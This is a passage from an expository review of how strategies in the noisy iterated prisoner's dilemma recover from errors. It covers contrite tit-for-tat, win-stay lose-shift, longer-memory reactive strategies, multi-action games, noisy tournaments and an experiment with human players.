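A player who remembers only the moves of the last round cannot tell retaliation for an earlier mistake from an unprovoked attack. Suppose player 1 defects by mistake in round 2, and player 2 retaliates in round 3 while player 1 cooperates. In round 4, player 1 remembers cooperating while player 2 defected, which is also what it would remember after an unprovoked attack. To tell the two apart, player 1 needs some record of round 2.

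The economist Robert Sugden proposed a way to keep that trace in 1986. Each player has a standing, good or bad, which both players update after every round. Boerlijst and colleagues give the rules:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects is in good standing only if, before that move, the player was in good standing and the other was in bad standing.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

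A contrite TFT player starts by cooperating, and defects only when in good standing against someone in bad standing. Two such players recover from a mistaken defection in two rounds:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both good |
| 2 | D, by mistake | C | Player 1 bad, player 2 good |
| 3 | C | D | Both good |
| 4 | C | C | Both good |

Player 2's defection in round 3 is justified, so player 1 does not retaliate. Each mistake therefore leads to two defections, the mistake itself and the other player's response. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01 in the endless game, two contrite players cooperate in about 98% of rounds and earn 1.96 each per round, slightly less than the 1.97 that two GTFT players earn.

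The advantage of contrite players over GTFT players is that they deter defection better. They always intend to retaliate against an unjustified defection, so an ALLD player earns only 0.05 per round against them, compared with 1.97 against GTFT players. An offender who accepts the punishment loses c in that round but avoids a further round of retaliation, which would lose them b. Accepting it is therefore worthwhile when δ > c/b, the same condition that makes cooperation worthwhile against TFT.

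ALLC players also do worse than the residents, earning 1.95 against contrite players. When a contrite player defects by mistake, another contrite player withholds the next donation and saves c, and the offender cooperates anyway. An ALLC player makes the donation and gains nothing from it. This small loss prevents ALLC from spreading among contrite players as it does among TFT players, which is why contrite TFT can meet Boyd's condition for evolutionary stability.

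Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no finite record of the two players' moves could replace standing. During a long run of alternating defections, only the player who started it is in bad standing after defecting, and that first defection may have happened before the record begins.

### When the players disagree about who is at fault

The rules work only if both players agree on the standings. Execution errors leave this agreement intact, but after a perception error each player can be sure of being in the right. In this example, player 1 misreads player 2's cooperation in round 2 as a defection:

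| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's view | Player 2's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | Player 2 defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | D | C | My defection was justified | Player 1 defected without cause |
| 4 | C | D | Player 2 defected without cause | My defection was justified |
| 5 | D | C | My defection was justified | Player 1 defected without cause |

The players keep alternating until another error interrupts them, as two TFT players would. Neither accepts the other's retaliation, because neither believes they deserved it. Contrition therefore works better when both sides can see a mistake, such as a late delivery, than when one side may misjudge what the other did.

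### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not require tracking standings. A player using it changes moves only after earning S or P, and so cooperates if the two players' moves matched in the last round and defects if they differed.

Suppose two such players are cooperating and player 1 defects by mistake. Player 1 earns T and so defects again, while player 2 earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. Each mistake leads to three defections, including the mistake itself, which is one more than between contrite players. Each player cooperates in 97% of rounds and earns 1.94.

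The round of mutual defection is necessary for the repair. After a round in which the moves differed, a win-stay, lose-shift player defects. If the other player also defects, the moves match and cooperation resumes. If the other player cooperates, the moves differ again, and that player loses c and only delays the return to cooperation. So a player who knows the other's rule does strictly better by following the same rule after such a round.

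The players recover from a misread move in the same way. If player 1 mistakes player 2's cooperation for a defection, player 1 defects in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate again. The players need not agree on who was at fault, because each responds only to whether their moves in the previous round matched.

### Why stability requires b to be at least 2c

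Win-stay, lose-shift has a weaker punishment than TFT. A player who defects once during mutual cooperation gains c in that round, because they receive b instead of b − c. In the next round both players defect, which costs the deviator b − c, and then cooperation resumes. With rare errors, defecting does not pay if

δ(b − c) ≥ c

As δ approaches 1, this becomes b ≥ 2c. Boerlijst and colleagues give the general condition for evolutionary stability as R + δR > T + δP, which is the same comparison over two rounds. In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift requires δ above 1/2, whereas TFT requires only δ above 1/3 to deter defection. With Axelrod's payoffs the condition becomes δ > 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is never stable in a game that may end.

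An ALLD player repeats this deviation. The win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates, earns S, switches to defection, earns P and switches back to cooperation. ALLD therefore averages b/2 and the other player −c/2. The residents earn b − c among themselves, which is at least b/2 when b is at least 2c. Errors raise this threshold for b slightly, to about 2.04 when c = 1 and ε = 0.01.

Although b = 3 is high enough for a win-stay, lose-shift population to keep out ALLD, such players cannot easily displace a population of defectors. They lose 0.47 per round against ALLD players and earn more on average than ALLD players only once they make up about 52% of the population. The threshold is about 1% for TFT and about half that for contrite TFT.

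Win-stay, lose-shift does better against ALLC than any other rule discussed here. If a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by mistake, the ALLC player keeps cooperating, so the defector earns T and continues to defect. The exploitation lasts until either player makes another mistake. In the long run it takes up half of all rounds, and the win-stay, lose-shift player averages 2.47 per round while the ALLC player averages 0.51. Members of a win-stay, lose-shift population earn 1.94 among themselves, so ALLC cannot drift into it.

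Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for deterministic rules that restore cooperation after execution errors when both players use them, exploit ALLC, and never let an opponent come out ahead in a repeatable cycle of moves. No rule based only on the last round's moves met all three requirements. TFT meets only the third, and win-stay, lose-shift meets only the first two.

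### The 1993 simulation and what tit-for-tat contributes

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation, which ended with GTFT, allowed only reactive strategies and no mutation. Their *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported evolutionary simulations with mutation and a wider range of randomised strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. They attributed its success to two advantages over TFT: it corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators. They suggested that cooperation in nature may often rest on this strategy.

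Since win-stay, lose-shift does so badly among defectors, it needs another strategy to reduce their numbers first. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated how much the other strategies present affect its success in large finite populations with rare mutations and errors. When the only strategies were ALLD and win-stay, lose-shift, the population settled on win-stay, lose-shift if b/c was above 3 under weak selection, or above about 3.6 under strong selection. Adding ALLC left the weak-selection threshold unchanged, but adding TFT as well lowered the threshold to 2 at any strength of selection.

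The value of 3 comes from a population with equal numbers of both strategies, where win-stay, lose-shift players average (b − c − c/2)/2 and ALLD players average (b/2)/2. Win-stay, lose-shift does better when b > 3c. TFT makes this comparison irrelevant because it can displace ALLD even when it starts from a very small share. Once TFT players are common, win-stay, lose-shift players earn 1 point per round against them, the same as TFT players earn among themselves, and 1.94 when they meet one another. They can therefore spread without facing a majority of defectors, and TFT never became the population's long-run strategy.

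The change around b = 2c is steep. In Imhof and colleagues' calculation for 10,000 players with c = 1, the population spent 6% of its time at win-stay, lose-shift when b = 2, and 96.5% when b = 2.5. Generous players can partly replace win-stay, lose-shift below the threshold. When Imhof and colleagues added a strategy that forgives one defection in ten, the population spent 67% of its time at that strategy and 30% at ALLD when b = 2. At b = 2.5, it still spent 94% of its time at win-stay, lose-shift.

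### Generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift in a noisy tournament

The competitors in these models are a few simple strategies or random variants of them. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) instead tested the three remedies against rules that people had designed to win. They added random execution errors to the environment of Axelrod's second tournament and entered generous and contrite versions of TFT, along with the standard and generous versions of win-stay, lose-shift. According to *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000), both versions of TFT did well, but neither version of win-stay, lose-shift did.

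Wu and Axelrod also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful rules become more common, and analysed the rules mathematically. They concluded that generosity is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise, but that contrition is even more effective when they have, because it restores cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They also found that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

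The original entrants had written their programs for a game without errors, and many of the programs would have responded to a mistake much as TFT does. The payoffs per round in the running example, with ε = 0.01, show why this matters:

| Rule | Against itself | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| GTFT | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.98 | −0.63 |
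| Contrite TFT | 1.96 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.94 | 1.00 | 2.47 | −0.47 |

A contrite player can repair only their own mistakes. If they defect by accident against a TFT player, they accept one retaliation and cooperation resumes. But if the TFT player makes the mistake, the contrite player punishes it, the TFT player copies the punishment, and the contrite player treats that as a new offence. The two then alternate defections until another error stops them, and overall they cooperate in only about two thirds of rounds. A GTFT player ends such a cycle by forgiving, whoever made the mistake.

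Generosity loses this advantage among contrite players. A contrite opponent accepts justified retaliation, so forgiving its mistakes achieves little, and a GTFT player still gives up 0.63 per round to every persistent defector.

Win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against both TFT and ALLD. After a mistake, a win-stay, lose-shift player and a TFT player repeat a three-round cycle in which only the TFT player cooperates, then neither does, then only the win-stay, lose-shift player does. The rule repairs mistakes only with partners who respond in a compatible way. This limitation matters less in an evolving population, where successful players increasingly meet others who use the same rule. That difference partly reconciles Wu and Axelrod's result with the 1993 simulation.

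### Simulations with standing

"The Logic of Contrition", the second part of the 1997 report by Boerlijst and colleagues, describes an evolutionary simulation that included both contrite TFT and win-stay, lose-shift. Each strategy consisted of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible combination of both players' last moves and standings. Successful strategies grew in proportion to their payoffs. In each time step, a new random mutant appeared with probability 0.01, at a share of 0.11% of the population. Mutants were more likely than not to have probabilities close to 0 or 1. The execution error rate was 0.001.

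They ran 100 simulations from a population of defectors for each of two payoff sets. Both had R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, but T was either 3.5, where win-stay, lose-shift is stable, or 5.5, where it is not:

| Final population | T = 3.5 | T = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite TFT or close variants | 71 | 79 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift or close variants | 20 | 0 |
| Remorse or close variants | 0 | 21 |
| Weakling or close variants | 9 | 0 |

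A player using Remorse cooperates only when in bad standing or after both players cooperated. Remorse is stable when the inequality required for win-stay, lose-shift is reversed, so one rule replaces the other in the table. A player using Weakling cooperates only when in bad standing, and two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Weakling can be stable only if T + S is less than R + P, which rules out the donation game.

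Contrite TFT won most often under both payoff sets. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of variants that behave almost identically to it, which gives random mutation more ways to produce it. It has no advantage over Remorse when the two are equally common, because they earn the same against each other and each earns R against itself. The simulations contained only execution errors, and according to Boerlijst and colleagues, contrite TFT cannot persist once players also misread moves.

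They therefore constructed Prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A player using it marks their own defections with one of two labels to keep count, and does not need to track the other player's standing. The rule repairs both kinds of error, with five defections per execution error. The longer punishment makes it stable under a weaker condition, which in the donation game with δ near 1 is b > 1.5c. It also makes the rule less vulnerable to ALLD, which can exploit it in one round out of three instead of one in two.

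### Taking turns

All these results assume simultaneous moves, but people and animals can often help each other only in turn. Axelrod gives the example of two young male baboons, one of which distracts the dominant male while the other mates. They swap roles on another occasion. In the alternating game, each player responds to a different pair of recent moves, so the mechanism by which win-stay, lose-shift repairs errors no longer works.

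When two win-stay, lose-shift players take turns, each cooperates (C) if the last two moves match and defects (D) if they differ. After a mistaken defection, the last two moves are C and D, so the next player defects. The last two moves are then both D, so the next player cooperates. This leaves D and C, so the player after that defects. From the mistake onward, the sequence is D, D, C, D, D, C, and so on, with cooperation on only one move in three until another error occurs.

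A different memory-one rule, firm-but-fair, works better here. A player using it defects only if they cooperated on their last move and the other player defected. If player 1 defects by mistake, player 2 defects once in reply. Player 1 then cooperates because their own last move was a defection, and player 2 cooperates too. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two states can carry out, including this rule, which they called Forgiver. They applied the replicator equation to games of 100 rounds with a 5% error rate.

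With b = 3 and c = 1, 77% of random starting populations reached a stable cooperative mixture, of which Forgiver made up 83%. Another 18% ended with Grim, whose users defect forever after the first defection they meet, and 5% ended with ALLD. With b = 2, only 33% reached a Forgiver-led mixture. ALLD exploits Forgiver every second round, just as it exploits win-stay, lose-shift. Zagorsky and colleagues also found that TFT and unconditional cooperators can invade a pure Forgiver population, so Forgiver's success depends on the other members of the mixture.

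Park and colleagues show that reactive strategies regain much of their importance when players take turns. In the alternating game, a player facing any memory-one opponent can replace their own memory-one strategy with a reactive one without changing either player's payoff. To test whether a strategy is an equilibrium, one need only compare it with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and reverse TFT. When players make errors, the fully cooperative memory-one equilibria form a line from GTFT to a randomised version of firm-but-fair. All of them require a precise probability of cooperating after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable, but in the simultaneous game win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if b/c is large enough and errors are rare.

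This limit applies to strategies based on moves alone. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite TFT remains evolutionarily stable when players take turns, and all their simulations of the alternating game ended with it or close variants. Players who can agree on standings therefore have a stable way to repair execution errors in both versions of the game.

### The rules compared

The figures below are for the simultaneous donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01. The fifth column gives the share of the population at which each strategy starts to earn more than ALLD.

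| Rule | Recovers from execution errors | Recovers from perception errors | Resists ALLD | Share needed to invade ALLD | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | Only through another error | Only through another error | Yes | About 1% | Other player's last move |
| GTFT | Yes, 1.5 defections per mistake | Yes | Only ties with it | Cannot invade | Other player's last move, and b/c and ε to set forgiveness |
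| Contrite TFT | Yes, 2 defections per mistake | Only through another error | Yes | About 0.5% | Both players' standings |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes, 3 defections per mistake | Yes | Yes, if b is above about 2c | About 52% | Both players' last moves, or own last move and payoff |

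## Reacting to several past moves or to more than two actions

A single defection after a long run of cooperation is probably a mistake, while two in a row are more likely deliberate. Players can tell these cases apart by looking further back than the last move, as people in noisy experiments often do. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Nikoleta Glynatsi, Ethan Akin, Martin Nowak and Christian Hilbe work out how forgiving such players can be without rewarding defection.

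### Strategies with a longer record

A reactive-n strategy gives a probability of cooperating after every possible sequence of the other player's last n moves. For n = 2 there are four sequences, CC, CD, DC and DD. Both letters describe the other player's moves, with the older move first. TFT's probabilities for these sequences are (1, 0, 1, 0), because it copies the other player's last move.

Tit-for-two-tats, (1, 1, 1, 0), defects only after its co-player defects twice in a row. Two such players don't retaliate against isolated mistakes, so with ε = 0.01 they cooperate in 99% of rounds, almost exactly as often as two ALLC players.

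Two-tits-for-tat, (1, 0, 0, 0), answers every defection with two. If player 1 defects by mistake, player 2 defects in the next two rounds. Player 1 starts retaliating before player 2 has finished, and from then on each player always has a recent defection to punish. Only several well-timed errors can restore cooperation, so the pair's cooperation rate approaches 0 as errors become rarer, while that of two TFT players stays at one half.

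### A finite list of tests

Showing that a strategy is an equilibrium requires, in principle, comparing it with every other strategy, including those with much longer memories. Glynatsi and colleagues reduce these comparisons to a finite list in two steps.

The first step extends the earlier result for players who react to one move. If player 2 uses a reactive-n strategy, any strategy for player 1 can be replaced with one that depends only on player 1's own last n moves. After each sequence of n moves, the replacement cooperates with the same probability as the original strategy did, averaged over everything else that has happened. It therefore produces each sequence as often as the original. Player 2 responds only to these sequences, so neither player's payoff changes. This means that player 1 has a best response that depends only on player 1's own last n moves.

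The second step replaces that best response with a deterministic one. If all but one of the substitute's probabilities are fixed, its payoff is a ratio of two linear functions of the remaining probability. As that probability increases, the ratio only rises, only falls or stays constant, so the probability can be set to 0 or 1 without lowering the payoff. Repeating this for each probability gives a best response whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

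This leaves 4 strategies to check for n = 1, 16 for n = 2 and 256 for n = 3. By comparison, there are 65,536 deterministic strategies that use both players' last two moves. Many of the 16 are equivalent in the long run, because a deterministic player who looks only at their own moves ends up repeating a fixed cycle, and two moves of memory allow only six cycles: C, D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD.

### How much a two-move partner can forgive

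Write the strategy as (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD). A partner must always return full cooperation, so p_CC = 1. Two tests determine the rest.

A player who strictly alternates between cooperation and defection shows the partner CD and DC in turn. Over two rounds, the alternator pays c once and expects to receive b(p_CD + p_DC). Mutual cooperation would have brought 2(b − c), so alternating does not pay if

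b(p_CD + p_DC) − c ≤ 2(b − c)

A player who always defects shows the partner DD in every round and earns b·p_DD, which must not exceed b − c. Rearranging the two inequalities gives the conditions for a partner in the donation game:

- p_CC = 1
- (p_CD + p_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b)
- p_DD ≤ 1 − c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, the average response to one defection in memory can be at most 0.75, and the response to two at most 0.5:

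| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Average after one defection | Partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Two-tits-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| GTFT | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Equal response to CD and DC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| GTFT with a one-round delay | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |

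Tit-for-two-tats fails for every b and c because it never punishes a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. That player earns b − c/2 per round, which is 1.5 in this example, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation. A steady defector (ALLD) earns nothing against it, so testing only ALLD would miss the problem.

The other three cycles add no further conditions. A CCD player's total over three rounds equals one round of steady cooperation plus two of alternation. A CDD player's total equals one round of steady defection plus two of alternation, and a CCDD player's total over four rounds equals one round of steady cooperation, one of steady defection and two of alternation. If neither steady defection nor alternation does better than steady cooperation, no mixture of the three can do better either.

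In *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, Lesigang and colleagues turn this splitting into a general theorem. Against a reactive-n player in an additive game, the other player has a best response that uses only their own last n − 1 moves. For n = 3, this cuts the strategies to check from 256 to 16. Five tests remain, steady defection and the cycles CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD, and Glynatsi and colleagues found the same five by comparing all the payoffs.

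In all five, if a share d of the moves in a cycle are defections, a partner's average probability of cooperating over that cycle can be at most 1 − d·c/b. When payoffs aren't additive, the longer cycles don't split into shorter ones, and an earlier version of the paper lists five inequalities for n = 2 and eighteen for n = 3.

### Counting defections

The conditions become simple for any n if players only count how many of the other's last n moves were defections and ignore their order. A counting strategy is a partner in the donation game exactly when it always cooperates after n cooperations and, after k defections in the last n moves, cooperates with probability at most

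1 − (k/n)·(c/b)

Each remembered defection therefore lowers the limit by c/(n·b). With b = 2 and c = 1, a player who remembers four moves can cooperate with probability 0.875 after one defection, 0.75 after two, 0.625 after three and 0.5 after four.

The size of this step makes defection exactly break even. A defection saves c at once but stays in the partner's memory for n rounds. In each of those rounds, it lowers the partner's probability of cooperating by c/(n·b), which reduces the defector's expected payoff by c/n, for a total loss of c. A longer memory spreads the punishment over more rounds but does not reduce the total required. After n defections, the limit is still 1 − c/b for any n.

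Counting does not save memory, because the player has to drop the oldest move when a new one arrives, and the count alone does not show whether that oldest move was a defection. LaPorte and colleagues use the count over two rounds as an example of a summary that players cannot update from its old value and the latest round. Their general theorem on replacing strategies therefore does not apply to the count. The partner condition still holds, because Glynatsi and colleagues prove it against all deviations, including those by players who don't count or who remember more than n rounds.

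### What survives execution errors

Almost all of these partners, like those that react to one move, remain approximate equilibria when errors are vanishingly rare. The exceptions include TFT, two-tits-for-tat, and delayed TFT, (1, 1, 0, 0), which copies the other player's move from two rounds ago. Players who use two-tits-for-tat end up defecting, while two delayed TFT players cooperate only half the time, as two TFT players do.

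Glynatsi and colleagues show that when the error rate is positive, players with longer memories can use variants of GTFT that punish with a delay and also sustain cooperation in an exact equilibrium. The simplest variant always cooperates if the other player cooperated k rounds ago, and otherwise cooperates with GTFT's usual probability. In an endless game, the delay changes when the other player loses a benefit but not how often, so every opponent still earns the same payoff.

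For n = 2, these cooperative equalizers form a line between GTFT and its delayed version. With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the intended probabilities of cooperating must average 0.745 over the two histories with one defection and equal 0.49 after two defections. Two players using any strategy on this line cooperate in 98% of rounds, so delaying or spreading the punishment doesn't affect how well they recover from mistakes.

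Delay matters if the game can end. In the die-throwing game (δ = 5/6) without errors, a player who responds after one round can forgive up to 40% of defections when b = 2 and c = 1. Another round of delay lowers this limit to 28%, because the game is more likely to end before the punishment.

Glynatsi and colleagues describe all reactive-n equalizers but leave open whether other reactive-n strategies with n ≥ 2 can also sustain cooperation in an exact equilibrium when the error rate is positive.

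### Why prompt punishment evolved

Glynatsi and colleagues then tested which strategies evolve, using the rare-mutation method with 100 players, b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each simulation started with defectors and introduced ten million random mutants, or twenty million for n = 3. They ran twenty simulations for each type of strategy and, in each run, recorded the strategy that resisted the most mutants. These strategies all fitted the partner conditions, as they continued to cooperate after full cooperation and cooperated much less often after defections.

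They also varied the cost of cooperation and the strength of selection. Cooperation rates were high only where partners were common. They counted a strategy as a partner only if it satisfied all the inequalities and cooperated with at least 95% probability after full cooperation.

Longer memories clearly increased cooperation among reactive-n strategies, but increased it much less among counting strategies. The timing of moves can therefore affect evolution even in the donation game, where it has no direct effect on payoffs.

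Longer memory probably helps partly because it changes which mutants random draws tend to produce. Glynatsi and colleagues compared the volume of the partner set with that of the set of strategies that sustain mutual defection, and found that the partners' relative volume grows with n. When b = 2c, the two sets are equally large for n = 1, but for n = 2 the conditions above make the partner set seven times as large as the other. Most random draws don't sustain defection because a strategy that does must give little in return for any pattern of cooperation, including alternation.

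The evolved two-move strategies usually cooperated less after CD than after DC, which means that they punished a defection at once instead of a round later. The equilibrium conditions for partners do not predict this difference. They restrict only the average of the two responses, so either order should do equally well. The games were also endless, so delayed punishment could not have come too late.

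Glynatsi and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect partners. Random mutation almost never produces a strategy with p_CC exactly equal to 1, but it does produce strategies with values such as 0.99, whose users occasionally defect after full cooperation. Among these near-partners, those that punished promptly resisted invasion better, an advantage that equilibrium analysis of exact partners does not capture.

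### More than two actions

Players may also be able to help partially, not just fully or not at all. *Direct reciprocity in multi-action repeated games* criticises the usual two-action models for leaving this out and adds actions between the two extremes. A reactive strategy then needs a separate set of probabilities for each action the other player might have taken. With three actions, it has six free parameters, compared with two when there are only two actions.

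The three groups of equilibria in the donation game are a special case of a result that Lesigang and colleagues proved in June 2026 for any additive game with finitely many actions. Two players using the same reactive strategy are in equilibrium exactly when there is a set S of actions for which four conditions hold:

- After any action in S, the player responds only with actions in S.
- If the opening moves affect long-run play, the player opens in a way that leads to actions in S.
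- An opponent who always plays one action from S earns the same whichever one it is.
- An opponent who always plays an action outside S earns no more than that.

The smallest set S that works contains exactly the actions that two users of the strategy play against each other in the long run. With m actions there are 2ᵐ − 1 possible sets, or seven for three actions, although the payoffs may rule some out. Any opponent who plays only actions in S earns the best possible payoff, regardless of their memory or how often they use each action. The conditions are all linear, so checking them does not require calculating how two users of the strategy would play.

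### An intermediate level of cooperation

Lesigang and colleagues illustrate this with a donation game that has a third action, moderation (M), which costs less than cooperation and gives a smaller benefit. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and gives 3, while moderation costs 0.5 and gives 2. The row player then earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other moderates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 1 | −1 |
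| **Moderate** | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 | 0 |

For equilibria that use a single action, the conditions limit the average benefit a player can give in response to the other actions:

| Action used | Response to that action | Limits on the average benefit given in response |
|---|---|---|
| C | Always C | 2.5 after M, 2 after D |
| M | Always M | 2.5 after C, 1.5 after D |
| D | Always D | 1 after C, 0.5 after M |

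A population can therefore get stuck at moderation, even though everyone would earn more from full cooperation. Suppose the residents respond to either C or M with M, and to D with D. Someone who always cooperates earns only 1 per round against them, while someone who always moderates earns 1.5.

In an equilibrium where players use several actions, those actions must give exactly equal payoffs. If players use both C and M, for example, cooperating lowers a player's immediate payoff by 0.5 more than moderating does, so it must bring exactly 0.5 more in return. Receiving C is worth 1 more than receiving M, so the other player must respond with C 50 percentage points more often after C than after M.

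The same conditions apply to costly punishment if the third action harms the other player. Suppose a player can give up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's by 2. That player could respond to defection with cooperation 80% of the time and punishment 20% of the time, and a player who always defects would average 2, the same as under mutual cooperation. Without punishment, the player could cooperate after at most two thirds of defections to keep that average from exceeding 2. But no equilibrium can consist of mutual punishment alone, because either player would get a higher payoff by no longer punishing.

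### Which of these equilibria evolved

Lesigang and colleagues ran twenty simulations, each with 100 players and a hundred million random mutants, again using the rare-mutation method. They varied the benefit of full cooperation from 2.2 to 4 and kept the other values from the example. A randomly drawn strategy almost never satisfies an equality exactly, so they also counted strategies that came close to meeting the conditions.

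Equilibria that use only moderation were the most common when the benefit of full cooperation was low. As that benefit increased, equilibria that use only cooperation replaced them. Part of this change is unsurprising, since mutual moderation earns more than mutual cooperation when the benefit of full cooperation is less than 2.5. The other five classes were rare throughout.

To explain the rest, Lesigang and colleagues examined how easily random mutation produces each class of equilibrium and how well each class resists invasion. To measure resistance, they generated 100 exact equilibria from each class and exposed each equilibrium to 100,000 random mutants. When full cooperation gave a payoff of 3, mutants invaded the moderation equilibria least often. When it gave 3.5, the moderation and cooperation equilibria resisted invasion about equally well, yet cooperation was much more common in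 the simulations.

The limits on responses account for much of that gap. At a benefit of 3.5, about 77% of random strategies that always return cooperation meet the remaining conditions for an equilibrium, compared with 26% of those that always return moderation and 0.5% of those that always return defection. Mutation therefore produces cooperative equilibria most easily.

Equilibria that use two actions have at most three free parameters, compared with four for those that use one action or all three, so random mutants come close to them less often. Equalizers, which use all three actions, don't have this disadvantage, but mutants invaded them more often than any other class.

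## Tournaments and human experiments with errors

Most of the models so far match a strategy against a short list of rivals or a stream of random mutants. Tournaments match it against programs that people wrote to win, and laboratory experiments record how people respond to execution errors.

### Tournaments with noise

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, held a computer tournament for a noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which a partner's outcome could differ from what the player intended. TFT did rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, which Bendor and colleagues define as cooperating more than one's partner does.

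This definition describes the outcome of a match, not a rule for choosing moves. GTFT fits it because, with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, a GTFT player cooperates in 98.0% of rounds against a TFT player, who cooperates in 97.1%. ALLC also fits it, so the result does not show how much forgiveness is best. Like TFT in Axelrod's tournaments, the generous entries must have done well without outscoring their partners.

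The 2025 reproduction of Axelrod's second tournament tests how errors affect a fully known field of entrants. Knight and colleagues made only small changes to the surviving code and corrected one bug. Danny Champion's program, which came second in 1980, did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves at the start of each match. The corrected program came 12th. Of the 63 strategies, 40 changed places, most by one to three ranks.

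When Knight and colleagues reversed each intended move with 1% probability, TFT fell from 1st place to 28th. Programs that had finished 47th, 43rd and 36th in 1980 took the top three places, and the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Matches averaged 151 moves, so two players made about three errors between them per match. By the earlier formula for TFT pairs, two TFT players cooperate in only about 64% of rounds in matches of these lengths, so TFT lost much of what it had gained from playing against similar programs.

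Knight and colleagues note that this test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have added some way of correcting errors if the tournament rules had included errors. The test shows how strategies designed for an error-free game perform when errors occur, but it doesn't show which strategies people would have designed for a noisy game.

Strategies that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better in these noisy runs, which seems to contradict Bendor and colleagues. The winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly below the average, and TFT cooperated in 70%. But Knight and colleagues ranked only the existing entries and did not test whether a more forgiving TFT would have done better. Wu and Axelrod tested this in the same environment, and their generous TFT did well. An entry can also have a low cooperation rate because it stops cooperating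 with hopeless opponents, while still forgiving mistakes by the others.

### How much the other entrants matter

Knight and colleagues also added the 209 strategies in the Python library that were not in the original tournament. They played all 272 strategies against one another and used the results to work out which strategy would have won if any one, two, three or four of the newcomers had joined the original field, a total of more than 78 million combinations. TFT won 85% of the combinations with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four.

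The 85% is higher than TFT's 63% in the repeated runs of the original tournament, probably because the newer figures are based on 250 repetitions of each match, which removes most of the luck that decided individual runs. The difference is probably not evidence that the newcomers helped TFT.

Larger additions changed the picture. The table shows TFT's rank in each field, including one with the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin:

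| Entrants | Error rate | TFT's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original field | 0 | 1st of 63 |
| Original field | 1% | 28th of 63 |
| Original field and the 2012 strategies | 0 | 4th of 73 |
| Original field and the whole library | 0 | 57th of 272 |
| Original field and the whole library | 1% | 70th of 272 |
| Original field and the whole library | 5% | 69th of 272 |

In the largest tournament, TFT no longer led even without errors, and adding errors lowered it by only another 12 or 13 places. Eleven of the top fifteen strategies in the error-free version were developed by training algorithms rather than designed by people. Some of the 1980 entries did well when errors were added. The best of them came 5th at an error rate of 1% and 3rd at 5%.

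A version of GTFT that forgives a third of defections came 3rd in the field with the 2012 strategies, scoring 2.819 points per round, just ahead of TFT's 2.812. There were no execution errors, but forgiveness can still help because some opponents defect at random or to test how the other player will respond.

A few opponents can largely determine a ranking. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the entries almost completely predicted its average score in the whole tournament. When Knight and colleagues repeated this analysis on their own results, the same five opponents accounted for 96% of the variation in average scores.

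### An experiment with execution errors

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people play when a computer sometimes reverses their moves. The 384 participants, recruited at Harvard, played a series of donation games for money. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed, so the two players together averaged about two errors per game.

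Participants knew both probabilities. They learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's actual move, not the intended one. The instructions called the moves A and B instead of cooperation and defection. Participants changed partners after each game and were matched so that no one's behaviour could influence their own future partners.

The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Fudenberg and colleagues also ran the game with b/c = 4 at an error rate of 1/16 and without errors. Cooperation changed over the course of some sessions as people learned, so the main analysis uses each person's last four games:

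| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Still cooperated after a first defection | Resumed cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
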